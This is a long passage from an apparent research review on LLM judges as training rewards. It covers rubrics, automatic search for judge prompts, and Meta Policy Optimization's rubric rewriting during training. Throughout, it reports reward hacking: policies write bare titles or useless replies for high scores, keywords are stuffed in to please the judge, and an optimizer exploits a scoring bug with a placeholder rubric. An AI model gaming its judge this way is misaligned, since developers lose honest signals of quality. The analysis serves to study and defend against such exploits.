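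In a separate test of what the checking program contributes, the researchers made 1,000 faulty answers and measured the judge's false-positive rate with and without the program. On answers that reasoned about the problem but never stated a final answer, the judge wrongly credited 15.1% of criteria without the program and 11.5% with it. On answers written to fool the judge, the rates were 21.2% and 18.0%. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% either way, so a test on ordinary answers alone would have missed the benefit. An 18% false-positive rate still leaves a policy plenty of errors to exploit. Some of them remain because a language model has to find the value before the program can check it.

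### What rubrics make easier, and what depends on their author

A rubric is easier to inspect than a rating. Mahmoud and colleagues could see that their policy met 60.4% of safety-disclaimer criteria, up from 25.6%, but complied less often with prohibitions. A single score from 1 to 10 would have hidden both changes. Whole-list scoring loses this advantage, although it often produced better policies than a weighted sum.

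A rubric is also easier to edit, because a weighted sum limits how much changing one criterion can affect the reward. Rewording the optional criterion in the bicarbonate example can move an answer's reward by at most 0.3/3.0, or 0.1. But GRPO's updates don't depend on the absolute size of the gaps between scores, so if all the answers score the same on the other three criteria, the optional one alone determines which answers training reinforces. Minor criteria therefore need careful wording too, especially late in training, when the policy meets most of the others.

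Little research has tested whether narrow questions make the reward less sensitive to paraphrase. None of these studies compared policies trained on reworded versions of a rubric with policies trained on reworded versions of a plain rating prompt. The closest evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where rewriting the science criteria one by one, without regrouping them, recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness.

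Results also depend heavily on what the rubric's writer knows. Gunjal and colleagues had six models write rubrics without reference answers, and the policies trained on those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, giving it reference answers raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%, a bigger difference than between the best and worst of the six models. Physicians already have such knowledge, and their HealthBench rubrics contain more prohibitions than RubricHub's. But Gunjal and colleagues compared only final scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether a policy would take longer to exploit the physicians' rubrics.

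## Can a better judge prompt be found by automatic search?

If a developer has answers that people have already scored, software can try many judge prompts on those answers and keep the one that makes the judge's scores agree best with the human scores. The judge's weights stay the same.

In symbols, the aim is to find

p* = argmax r(p, D)

where p is a judge prompt, D is a development set of answers with human labels, and r measures how well the judge's verdicts match the labels when it uses p. For ratings, r is usually a rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge puts the answers in the same order as people do and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. For choices, it can be the share of matching verdicts. There are far too many possible prompts to test them all, so search methods use the results of earlier tests to decide what to try next. Labeled answers that played no part in the search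 then show whether the improvement holds.

### One search cycle

Cao, Driouich and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Judge*, describe a simple version of the cycle. Their judge decides how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, and the starting prompt defines six scores from 0 (different topics) to 1 (completely equivalent). Each round has five steps:

1. Software sorts the labeled examples into groups of similar ones and picks one from each group. The experiment had three groups, so it used three examples.
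2. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores the examples with the current prompt.
3. A language model reads the judge's mistakes and writes feedback on how to improve the prompt.
4. GPT-4 rewrites the prompt in light of the feedback.
5. The cycle starts again with the new prompt. It ends when a prompt scores above a set threshold, or after ten rounds.

This method always continues from the latest rewrite, while most search methods keep the best prompt found so far. If no prompt reaches the threshold, it therefore returns its last rewrite without testing it.

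On three sets of questions, the chance that the judge scored a correct answer above an incorrect one rose from 78% with the starting prompt to 91% with the final one. Adding the examples to the starting prompt without rewriting it gave 83%. On a separate set of sentence pairs, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores under the final prompt, compared with 0.67 under the starting prompt. The final prompt was much longer and included an instruction to adjust scores in response to feedback, which a judge doesn't normally get when it scores a new answer.

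### Searching over the parts of a prompt

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, search over the structure of the prompt instead of its wording. Their method, Heuristic Prompting Strategy Search, combines eight factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Scale | 1–3, 1–5, 1–10, 1–50 or 1–100 |
| Examples scored by people | 0, 3, 5 or 10 |
| Criteria | None, written by people, or written by the judge |
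| Reference answer | None, written by the judge beforehand, or written by the judge while grading |
| Explanation | None, before the score, or after it |
| Evaluation steps | None, or written by the judge |
| Questions specific to the task | None, or written by the judge |
| Order of the instructions, the rules and the text to be judged | Any of six |

These options make 12,960 combinations. The search starts from the MT-Bench prompt of Zheng and colleagues and changes one factor at a time, which gives 21 prompts including the original. Comparing their scores gives a first estimate of how much each option helps. In every round, the method keeps the five best prompts and makes two new variants of each.

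About 80% of the time, a variant changes one factor. The method gives each possible change a value

B = A(new) − A(old) + λ√(ln t / M)

where A is the estimated benefit of an option, t is the number of steps so far, M is how often the new option has appeared, and λ is a constant. It then picks a change at random, with higher odds for higher values of B. The last term favors options that the search has rarely tried, since their estimates may be wrong. The other 20% of the time, the method builds the untested combination whose options have the highest total benefit. In all it tests 71 prompts, about 0.5% of the possible ones.

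Wen and colleagues used half of each dataset for the search and the other half for the final test. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores for their two judges.

| Texts judged | GPT-4o-mini: starting prompt | Found by search | Qwen2.5-14B: starting prompt | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.432 | 0.564 | 0.454 | 0.560 |
| Conversation | 0.562 | 0.740 | 0.511 | 0.697 |
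| Hotel descriptions | 0.346 | 0.431 | 0.321 | 0.366 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.335 | 0.405 | 0.241 | 0.398 |
| Stories | 0.464 | 0.545 | 0.406 | 0.519 |

The average relative gain was 29.4%. Searching for a prompt to judge one quality on one dataset cost about $8 with GPT-4o-mini. Gains were smaller when the judge chose between two answers. Across three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-14B picked the answer that people preferred 72.5% of the time with the MT-Bench prompt, 76.7% with the best hand-designed prompt and 80.5% with the one found by search.

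The judge's performance varied widely with the prompt. When GPT-4o-mini rated the complexity of stories in the development set, the correlation was 0.458 with the starting prompt, 0.617 with the best prompt tried and −0.046 with the worst. The worst prompt differed from the starting one only in telling the judge to write its own story first and take that into account. But a similar instruction was part of the best prompt for Qwen2.5-14B when it rated how informative restaurant descriptions were. The effect of a prompt option depends on the judge, the task and the rest of the prompt.

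Some of the winning prompts look odd. The best one for complexity put the story first and the task description last. For the coherence of conversations, the best prompt for Qwen2.5-14B contained no criteria, although it included evaluation steps and questions that the judge had written for itself. This doesn't mean that criteria are harmful, because two of the four best prompts that Wen and colleagues print have no criteria, but so do two of the four worst. On average across all tasks, human-written criteria raised the correlation by about 0.01 compared with no criteria.

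### Learning from the judge's mistakes

HPSS uses only each prompt's score. In reflective search, a language model also reads what the judge wrote about particular answers and proposes a revised prompt that addresses the judge's mistakes. The best-known method of this kind is GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for a judge. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, tests new ones on a small batch of examples, and then tests the promising ones on more. If one prompt is best on short essays and another on essays full of statistics, GEPA keeps both, even if the second has a lower average, because a later revision may build on its strength.

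GEPA's results for judges are mixed. In *AltRA-Test* (2026), six small open models judged moral dilemmas and hate speech, and GEPA changed their agreement with human annotators by −0.02 to +0.06 compared with a plain prompt. On hate speech, adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped all six models more than GEPA did.

These methods need labeled answers, and most answers in an ordinary sample are easy to judge. AutoPrompt, introduced by Levi, Brosh and Friedmann in 2024, creates hard ones. A language model writes cases close to the boundary between two labels, and a person or another model labels them. For the essay judge, a boundary case might be an essay that answers an objection nobody would raise. The system tests the current prompt on these cases, then gives a language model the errors and the scores of earlier prompts so that it can write a better prompt. The system tests the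 new prompt on the next round of cases. This method makes good use of a small number of labels, but the cases reflect a model's predictions of what is difficult, and a policy in training may produce other difficult cases.

Judges of images pose a further problem. To revise the prompt, a language model has to look at several of the judge's mistakes at once, and current models handle more than about five to ten images poorly. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the images with written descriptions. A general description may omit the very flaw that the judge missed, such as a hand with six fingers, so their method also searches for a good description prompt. It works on two levels:

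- In the inner loop, a language model proposes several description prompts. Each one leads to a different revision of the judge prompt, and its score is the amount by which that revision reduces the judge's errors.
- In the outer loop, the method takes the best description prompt, uses it to revise the judge prompt, and starts again with new mistakes.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, tried this with three judges and four datasets. The table gives macro-F1, which weights all labels equally.

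| Task | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: before | After | Llama 4 Scout: before | After | Llama 4 Maverick: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the image safe? | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Does it match the text? (yes or no) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| How well does it match? (1–7) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| How natural does it look? (1–7) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

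The starting prompts were bare questions such as "Is this ad image safe or unsafe?", which left plenty of room to improve. Other search methods achieved much of the same improvement. On image safety, the two-level method beat the best of them by 0.17 with Maverick but by only 0.02 with each of the other judges, a difference of about two of the 110 test images. For the yes-or-no matching task, the search expanded a one-line prompt into a list of rules, such as treating "two" as exactly two and ignoring claims that a picture can't show. A developer can read these rules and remove a bad one before training.

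### Repeating the search

Even if the judge and its prompt stay the same, they may agree less with people over time because the answers being judged change. Kleinkop and colleagues call this judge drift. Their system, PromptOps, runs the search again as new human feedback arrives. It decides separately when to search, which method to use, which feedback to learn from and how to change the prompt.

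They tested it on conversations between customers and online shopping assistants, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge rated 500 turns one after another, and the system revised the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores. The table shows each method's median reduction in GPT-5.4-nano's error across three runs on one kind of stream, compared with a prompt that never changed.

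| Method | Before the change | Right after it | After the next revision | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 54.3% | −8.4% | −3.9% | 31.8% |
| GEPA | 52.8% | 1.1% | 16.5% | 16.3% |
| GEPA, then choosing examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Choosing examples | 10.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 10.9% |

Rewriting the rubric halved the judge's error at first, but once the mix of conversations changed, the rewritten rubric did worse than the original prompt. The prompts found by search had probably specialized in the conversations they were tuned on, although Kleinkop and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. On all the streams and with both judges, every method they retained did worse after the change but beat the unchanged prompt again by the end.

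Searching when recent errors were high, instead of on a schedule, reduced the rubric method's average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47 points. But this requires a steady supply of human ratings, which the experiment provided immediately after every turn. Maintaining the prompt can also take many tokens. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the most accurate method used almost 19 million over 500 turns.

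### Does closer agreement make a better reward?

There is a good case for searching for a judge prompt before training. A judge that misranks ordinary answers sends the policy in the wrong direction from the first batch, and prompts found by search reduce such errors on answers outside the development set. Some also work on other datasets. When Wen and colleagues reused one to judge the same quality in a different dataset, it beat two hand-designed prompts in seven of eight cases.

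However, all of these answers came from models that had not been trained to please the judge. Agreement is an average over a fixed set, in which each kind of answer counts according to how common it is. Training changes how common each kind is. Suppose that 1% of the essays in the development set contain invented statistics, and that two judge prompts make the following errors:

| | Errors on ordinary essays | Errors on essays with invented statistics | Overall, when 1% have them | Overall, when 60% have them |
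|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Prompt B | 10% | 90% | 10.8% | 58% |

The search picks prompt B because it makes about half as many errors. If most of B's errors on the second kind of essay are wrong acceptances, training then makes that kind more common, and B becomes by far the worse judge. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues more generally that a judge can match the labels better while keeping a class of mistakes too rare to affect its measured agreement but common enough for an optimizer to find. The experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues fit this argument, since GPT-4o-mini trailed the stronger judge by only a few points on a fixed set of answers, yet the policy exploited it far more.

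GRPO compares answers to the same task, so agreement should be measured within each task. For news summaries, Wen and colleagues came close to this by computing the correlation among summaries of each article and then averaging over articles. For the other datasets, they ranked all the answers together. A judge can do well on that measure by scoring every answer low on hard tasks and high on easy ones, even if it can't tell which answer to a given task is better. The gains on summaries are therefore the most relevant to training.

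A search can also fit its development set too closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. Its prompt was tuned on 15 directories of code and matched the labels exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may come from a difference in labeling, because senior engineers scored the 15 directories and a language model tuned to imitate the engineers labeled the rest.

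Luck alone can produce a large part of such a gap when the set is small. A prompt whose true rate of agreement with the labels is 52% has a 2.5% chance of matching at least 12 of 15. If a search tries 20 such prompts with independent errors, there is about a 40% chance that at least one reaches that score, and the search keeps the highest scorer. Variants of one prompt tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers this chance, but picking the highest scorer still biases the reported agreement upward.

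Wahi's results on all 54 directories were much less impressive. The judge matched 25 labels with its original prompt, and between 23 and 25 during four rounds of adding stricter definitions, score limits and checking instructions. Asking for the reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised the count to 28. Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric has little effect and that the order of the output matters more. A difference of three to five directories is weak support for this, and Wen and colleagues found that the order made almost no difference to their judges on average.

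The search will also exploit mistakes in its own scoring software. In Wahi's early prototype, the optimizing model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any scores, and the software recorded a 3 for each missing one. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's erratic 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric. Someone noticed this only during a manual check. Errors in the labels also pass into the prompt. *When Gradients Collide* (2026), which studies searches with several goals at once, warns that the prompts they produce inherit the biases of both the human labels and the underlying models.

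### When the judged model's own prompt is the target

The same search methods can also rewrite the instructions of the model that the judge grades, to raise the judge's score. This resembles reinforcement learning but changes the model's instructions instead of its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares these two methods and best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the judge picks one. The paper is a theoretical analysis and reports no new experiments on language models. Its main example comes from Wahi's own earlier work on contract review.

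In that example, a judge checked whether a model's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and it gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the model's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no better at finding problems in contracts. Testing the new prompt on fresh contracts with the same judge would not have revealed this, because the judge would have rewarded the keywords there too. In a separate incident, a bug had reversed some of the human labels, and the optimizer deleted correct rules on tax clauses from the prompt to match the reversed labels.

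A few lines of prompt text can't change a model as much as new weights can, but they don't necessarily do less damage, because small changes are enough when the judge overrates something the model already does. Wahi shows this with a calculation involving five possible answers, whose average true quality starts at 0.31. If the imaginary judge overrates two rare, poor answers, best-of-n selection first raises true quality to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as n grows, while a method with limited reach, standing in for prompt changes, ends at 0.60. If the judge instead overrates a poor answer that is already common, the limited method lowers true quality to 0.04 while the judge's score rises to 0.87.

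A limit on how much the model's behavior changes gives more protection than a limit on how much text changes. If the judge's error on any answer lies within a range of width M, then

change in average overestimate ≤ M√(KL/2)

where KL is the KL divergence between the new model's answers and the original's. With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 lets the average overestimate grow by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2 the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. A cap on the number of edits provides no such bound, because one short instruction can change every answer.

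### Searched prompts as training rewards

The studies of HPSS, two-level search, PromptOps and the simple cycle of Cao and colleagues measured how well the judge agreed with people, but did not train a policy with the prompts they found. The Meta Policy Optimization study did train a policy with a prompt from AutoPrompt, one of its fixed judge prompts, and compared it with policies whose judge prompt changed during training.

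Another related experiment changed the judge's weights instead of its prompt. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), researchers trained a judge with 32 billion parameters and had it compare 16 answers to each task in a knockout tournament. They used the results to train a policy with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The policy did better than one trained on GPT-4o's choices. This suggests that improving a judge can improve the policy trained on its choices, but a prompt search would have to improve the judge without changing its weights.

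Comparisons of hand-written prompts give mixed evidence on whether closer agreement with human or reference labels leads to a better policy. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the prompt whose judgments agreed slightly better with people's also trained the better policy. Zhang and colleagues found that the 0-to-10 scale usually trained better policies, even with a judge whose scores on that scale agreed less with reference labels. A search for the highest agreement could therefore have rejected that scale.

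## How does Meta Policy Optimization rewrite the judge prompt during training?

Meta Policy Optimization (MPO) revises the judge prompt during training, whereas a prompt found by search stays the same even as the policy's answers change. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) proposed MPO in *Toward Evaluative Thinking* because policies learn to exploit fixed judge prompts and people spend a lot of time writing them. They compared MPO with training under several fixed prompts, and those fixed-prompt runs are also useful evidence on the effect of wording.

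### A third model edits the rubric

MPO uses a third language model, the meta-reward model, to rewrite the judge's rubric. Kim and colleagues compare the policy to a student, the judge to a junior instructor and the meta-reward model to a senior instructor. Training changes only the policy's weights.

After every k batches (10 in the essay experiment), software picks n of the policy's answers at random from the batches since the last rewrite. For each one, the meta-reward model receives a description of the task, the particular instruction, the answer, the current rubric and the judge's score. If the task has a reference solution, it receives that too. It then works in three steps:

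1. Analysis. It writes a critique of the score. Its instructions ask whether the answer got more points than it deserved, whether the rubric overlooks anything important, and whether the points add up.
2. Refinement. It drafts a new rubric that responds to the critique. It can add criteria, describe existing ones in more detail, give examples and change the scale.
3. Merging. The n answers have now produced n draft rubrics. The meta-reward model combines them into one, which the judge uses until the next rewrite.

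These steps use the same instructions for every kind of task. With ten sampled answers, a rewrite takes 21 calls to the meta-reward model, for ten critiques, ten drafts and one merge. The essay experiment makes 640 judge calls between rewrites, so the rewriting adds little computation, although a longer rubric adds tokens to every judge call.

The meta-reward model receives no human scores. Unlike prompt search or RubricArmor, MPO doesn't test a new rubric before the judge starts using it. The instructions also include a question about whether a score is inflated, but none about whether it is too low.

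### One bad answer and the rewrite it prompted

Kim and colleagues give an example from a training run in which the policy was asked to write an essay of no more than 350 words arguing that the US Drug Enforcement Agency does more harm than good. The policy replied, "I'm ready when you are. Please provide the essay instruction." The judge gave this reply 3 out of 5.

The meta-reward model's critique described the score of 3 as misleading because the student hadn't written an essay. It recommended 0 points each for following the task, relevance, argument and counterarguments. The model then drafted a 10-point category called "Task Alignment and Argument Clarity". To earn all 10 points, an essay has to argue the claim with evidence and meet "the required word count". A 0 is for essays that are off topic and far too short.

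The new category should stop the judge from giving such a reply a middling score, but Kim and colleagues don't report what it scored under the new rubric. The length rule is also unclear, because the instruction set a maximum and no minimum. The rule may not have lasted, either, since the full rubric they print from the end of one run has a category with the same name and nearly the same descriptions but no mention of length. They don't say which run the example came from, so a later merge may have dropped the rule, or the printed rubric may come from a run that never had it.

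### The argument for a finer rubric

Kim and colleagues explain why rewriting should help with a piece of theory. A rubric sorts answers into groups, and every answer in a group gets the same reward. In their model, that reward is the group's average true quality:

R(o) = average of r(s) over all answers s in group o

Here r(s) is the true quality of answer s, which nobody can observe. Suppose four essays have true qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a coarse rubric, the judge rates the first two as weak and the others as good, so the rewards are 3, 3, 7 and 7, and the policy can't learn that the fourth essay is better than the third. Now suppose a new rubric also separates good essays that answer an objection from those that don't. If the fourth essay answers one and the third doesn't, the rewards become 3, 3, 6 and 8.

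The theory requires each new group to lie entirely inside an old one. Under that condition, splitting groups never makes the rewards less accurate on average. In the example, the mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.5.

This depends on the judge giving each group its true average. If the judge splits the good essays by whether they have headings, and the essay worth 6 has them, it may give that essay an 8 and the better one a 6. The mean squared error then rises to 2.5, so the finer rubric is worse than the coarse one. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about methods that keep a criterion because it spreads scores out, since a criterion can separate answers without preferring the better one.

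The rewrites don't follow the theory closely. The instructions don't require the meta-reward model to keep the old boundaries between groups. In the run whose rubrics are printed in full, the first rewrite produced six categories, each scored in whole points from 0 to 5. After the fortieth, the rubric had the same six categories, with twice the points but still only six described levels in each: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The judge could give a 7, but the rubric doesn't describe that score.

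### The essay experiment

The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and the judge and meta-reward model were Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 26,013 writing instructions from sources such as English exams and Change My View, an online debating forum. The policy went through the instructions once, in batches of 64, and wrote up to 400 tokens per essay. The judge prompt was rewritten every 10 batches, 40 times in all.

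MPO started from a bare prompt that told the judge to act as an English instructor, concentrate on the "discourse" aspect of the text and give a whole number from 0 to 5. The researchers also trained policies with three prompts that never changed:

- the same initial prompt;
- an expert rubric from a 2012 competition on automated essay scoring, with several pages of questions about ideas, organization, style, voice and language;
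- a prompt that AutoPrompt, the search method that tests prompts on borderline cases, had produced with GPT-4o.

Each trained policy wrote essays for 4,096 new instructions, and GPT-4o compared the essays in pairs. The results are Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. MPO used the 72-billion-parameter meta-reward model in both columns.

| Judge prompt in training | Elo with 32B judge | Elo with 72B judge |
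|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by MPO | 1168 | 1244 |
| Expert rubric | 1084 | 706 |
| Initial prompt | 984 | 1111 |
| AutoPrompt | 970 | 1050 |
| None (untrained policy) | 794 | 889 |

MPO came first with both judges. Its lead over the best fixed prompt corresponds to an expected win rate of 62% with the smaller judge and 68% with the larger one.

The two columns are separate contests, each with an average rating of 1000, so ratings are comparable only within a column. The untrained policy is the same model in both, yet its rating is 95 points higher in the right column, probably because one opponent there was so weak. MPO's lead over the untrained policy is 374 points with the 32B judge and 355 with the 72B judge, so the table doesn't show that the larger judge trained a better policy.

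A third contest compared the four combinations of small and large judges and meta-reward models. Using the large meta-reward model instead of the small one added 32 points with the small judge and 52 with the large judge. Using the large judge instead of the small one added only 12 points with the small meta-reward model and 32 with the large one. These ratings suggest that the size of the meta-reward model matters more, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the size of the judge matters most. Neither conclusion is secure, because the differences are modest and Kim and colleagues don't report repeating any of the four training runs.

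### The policy that wrote only titles

The policy rated 706, far below the untrained policy, had stopped writing essays. It often produced only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility". The 72B judge, using the expert rubric, often gave these titles 4 or 5 out of 5.

A note at the end of the expert rubric already limited a very brief paper of two or three sentences to 2 points, and a title is shorter than that. The judge had this rule in its prompt but didn't apply it, much as the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' work credited half-met criteria despite an instruction not to. Conflicting scales may have been part of the problem. The rubric has four categories worth up to 6 points and a fifth worth up to 4, while Kim and colleagues report the judge's scores out of 5.

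The policy failed again in two more training runs with the same random seed, so a one-off glitch is unlikely. These runs don't show how often the prompt would fail, because they started from the same random choices, and a different seed might have led the policy away from titles. With the 32B judge, the same rubric produced the best of the fixed-prompt policies.

### What the fixed prompts show about wording

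Within each column of the table, the three fixed-prompt policies had the same judge model, starting weights and training data, and differed only in the judge prompt. With the 32B judge, the best of the three scored 114 points above the worst, for an expected win rate of 66% against it. With the 72B judge, the gap was 405 points and the expected win rate was 91%, so the judge prompt alone could determine whether training produced a useful policy or a broken one.

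The ranking of the prompts also changed with the judge. Of the three prompts, the expert rubric was the best with the 32B judge but the worst with the 72B judge, where the bare initial prompt was the best. A developer who chose a prompt by testing on the 32B judge would therefore have picked the one that failed with the 72B judge.

The prompts in these comparisons, however, differ in criteria, length, level of detail and even which qualities they reward, so they are not paraphrases of one another. AutoPrompt's version reserves a 5 for essays with a "distinctive, memorable voice, exceptional creativity, and an engaging narrative", which suits a story better than an argument about drug enforcement. It also tells the judge to score strong imagery generously "to address the previous underestimation in grading", a phrase left over from the search that is meaningless to a judge given only the final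 prompt.

Apart from the failed run, each prompt also apparently had only one training run. The standard deviations that Kim and colleagues report, from 7 to 17 points, seem to come from repeating GPT-4o's comparisons, not the training. Yue and Vance saw very different behavior across five runs with the same judge, so we can't conclude anything from a difference like the 14 points between the initial prompt and AutoPrompt's. The collapse is more convincing because it recurred and the policy's output changed so completely.

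### A prompt refined over 60 training runs

Kim and colleagues also compared MPO with a prompt that people had improved by hand over more than 60 PPO runs. The prompt comes from *Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares two authors with the MPO paper. The researchers changed the prompt after seeing how the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy gamed its rewards, both to block those tricks and to match human scores better. With this prompt, the judge rates flow, organization and balance from 0 to 5, and gives lower scores to essays that are unfinished, not in English or full of nonsense.

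In an Elo comparison of four policies, MPO rated higher than manual prompt engineering, by 1039 to 894 with the 32B judge and 1064 to 1003 with the 72B judge. These ratings imply expected win rates of 70% and 59%. A single MPO run therefore did at least as well as a long period of manual work, which is probably MPO's most attractive practical result.

But the hand-made prompt had a narrower purpose. *Align to Structure* aimed for well-organized long texts, including essays of about 1,000 words, and the prompt has no criteria for evidence or counterarguments. MPO's rubric covers both. GPT-4o judged the quality of short essays, many of them arguments.

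The earlier work also dealt with short answers outside the judge prompt, by reducing the score in proportion to the missing length:

new score = score × (1 − α × missing share of the requested length)

With α set to 1 and a target of 350 words, the 12-word title about robots would keep 3.4% of its score, so a 5 would become 0.17. A length check in code would therefore have given titles almost no reward, whatever score the judge gave them, without any change to the judge prompt. Kim and colleagues don't say whether any of the MPO or fixed-prompt runs used this formula.

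### Summaries, moral dilemmas and math

Kim and colleagues tried MPO on three other tasks with a 32B model as both judge and meta-reward model. The table shows results for all four policies. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighboring words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Judge prompt in training | Summaries: ROUGE-2 | Summaries: Elo | Moral dilemmas: accuracy | Math: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
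| None (untrained policy) | 20.8 | 819 | 33.8% | 17.9% |
| Initial prompt | 23.6 | 953 | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 22.0 | 1149 | 58.7% | 49.3% |
| Rewritten by MPO | 25.0 | 1079 | 68.6% | 50.4% |

MPO's summaries of US legislation were closest to the human ones on every version of ROUGE, but GPT-4o preferred those from the AutoPrompt policy, with an expected win rate of 60%. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favor policies trained with a rubric that it helped write. They didn't test this, and it can't fully explain the result, since GPT-4o also helped write AutoPrompt's essay prompt but ranked the policies trained with it below ones trained with the bare prompt. Neither measure is enough to determine which summaries were better, because ROUGE counts shared words and can miss a false statement, and GPT-4o can favor a summary for reasons other than its quality.

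In the moral dilemmas, people on Reddit described something they had done, and the policy had to reason about whether it was right or wrong and give a verdict. The judge scored only the reasoning. MPO beat the initial prompt by almost 5 points on accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the community's. Accuracy doesn't depend on GPT-4o, so the lead looks solid, but some of it could come from learning the more common verdict. After the first rewrite, all the rubric's sample answers on logic, insight and principles, from the best level to the worst, reached the verdict "WRONG". After the twentieth, they all reached "RIGHT". A judge that sees only one verdict in its examples may start to favor it. Kim and colleagues mention that one verdict is more common in the data but don't report what a policy would score by always giving it.

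On math, MPO's policy solved only 55 more of the 5,056 problems than AutoPrompt's, a difference that chance could easily produce. The judge prompt had less influence here because about half of the rewards, chosen at random, depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Kim and colleagues kept 21 judge prompts for different kinds of problem, but they think the advice in them was still too general to help much with the steps of any one solution.

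These runs also fill part of the gap left by the studies of prompt search, which didn't train policies. Searching for a prompt before training didn't reliably improve on the initial prompt, which was a few plain sentences. AutoPrompt's prompt did much better than the initial one on summaries, as judged by GPT-4o, about the same on math, and worse on moral dilemmas. On essays, it did about as well with one judge and worse with the other.

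### What changed in the rubrics

Most of the useful editing happened early. The average length of a rubric item jumped after the first rewrite of the essay rubric, grew for another 5 to 10 rewrites, and then leveled off. Kim and colleagues read the rubrics and found that later changes were mostly minor. Ten rewrites take up a quarter of the run, so for the rest of it the policy trained against a rubric that hardly changed. The researchers suggest replacing the fixed rewrite schedule with one that responds to how training is going.

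Later rubrics were also stricter. When Kim and colleagues scored 1,000 test essays with rubrics from various stages of one run, the later rubrics generally awarded a smaller share of the available points. The researchers read this as a sign that the feedback had become more accurate, but they didn't compare the scores with human ones, so the stricter rubrics may not have been more accurate.

Details from particular answers ended up in rubrics meant for all of them. One final essay rubric's example of a factual error is an essay that calls the cement company CEMEX a sugar producer. The final rubric for summaries gives full marks for faithfulness only if a summary mentions items such as a ban on certifying election results without counting provisional ballots, which can be relevant to very few bills. A judge may ignore such lines when they don't apply, or it may take points from a good summary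 for leaving out something that was never in the bill.

Rewriting the judge prompt also makes the training curves hard to interpret. The essay judge could initially award at most 5 points, but one final rubric adds up to 60 and another to 125. Rising rewards in an MPO run therefore don't show that the essays are improving, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They also plot the share of available points, but what that share measures changes with each rewrite.

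The growing scale could also have helped MPO independently of any improvement in the criteria. The policy trained on the raw totals. When training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, a judge score that can reach 125 outweighs the penalty far more than one that stops at 5, unless the penalty is scaled up to match. The MPO policies may therefore have had more freedom to change. Kim and colleagues track how far each policy drifted but report no run that separates this effect from the effect of the criteria.

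### Did the rewriting itself help?

Policies trained with MPO also hacked the reward at some points in training, by writing only titles, answering in Chinese or producing very short, useless replies. Kim and colleagues report that the rewrites caught these cases, but not how common such replies became or how many rewrites it took to stop them. The final ratings suggest that the policies recovered.

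The meta-reward model can catch a trick only if it appears in the answers the model reads. If it reads 10 answers at each rewrite, it has about a 10% chance of seeing a trick used in 1% of answers, and an 89% chance if 20% use it. (Kim and colleagues don't give the number of answers they sampled.) So the trick will usually be caught only after the policy has begun to rely on it. The meta-reward model must also recognize the answer as bad. It came from the same family as the judge and in some runs was the same model, so the two probably miss some of the same flaws. Titles are easy to spot, but an invented statistic in a fluent essay is much harder, and this experiment provides no evidence that MPO would remove it.

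GPT-4o's ratings might not reveal such a problem either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a policy that got a high Elo rating from an independent judge even though 94% of its answers opened with the same line. Kim and colleagues don't report whether their policy's essays had become alike, and no person rated the essays.

The most useful missing experiment would train a new policy with the final rubric from an MPO run, without rewriting it. If that policy did as well, the gain would come from having a long, detailed rubric, and a developer could write one beforehand or reuse MPO's. If it did worse, the timing of the rewrites would matter. The final text may account for most of the gain, since the rubrics changed little after the first quarter of the run. But a weak policy might get only low scores under a demanding rubric at first, and a new policy could find loopholes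 that the old one never tried.

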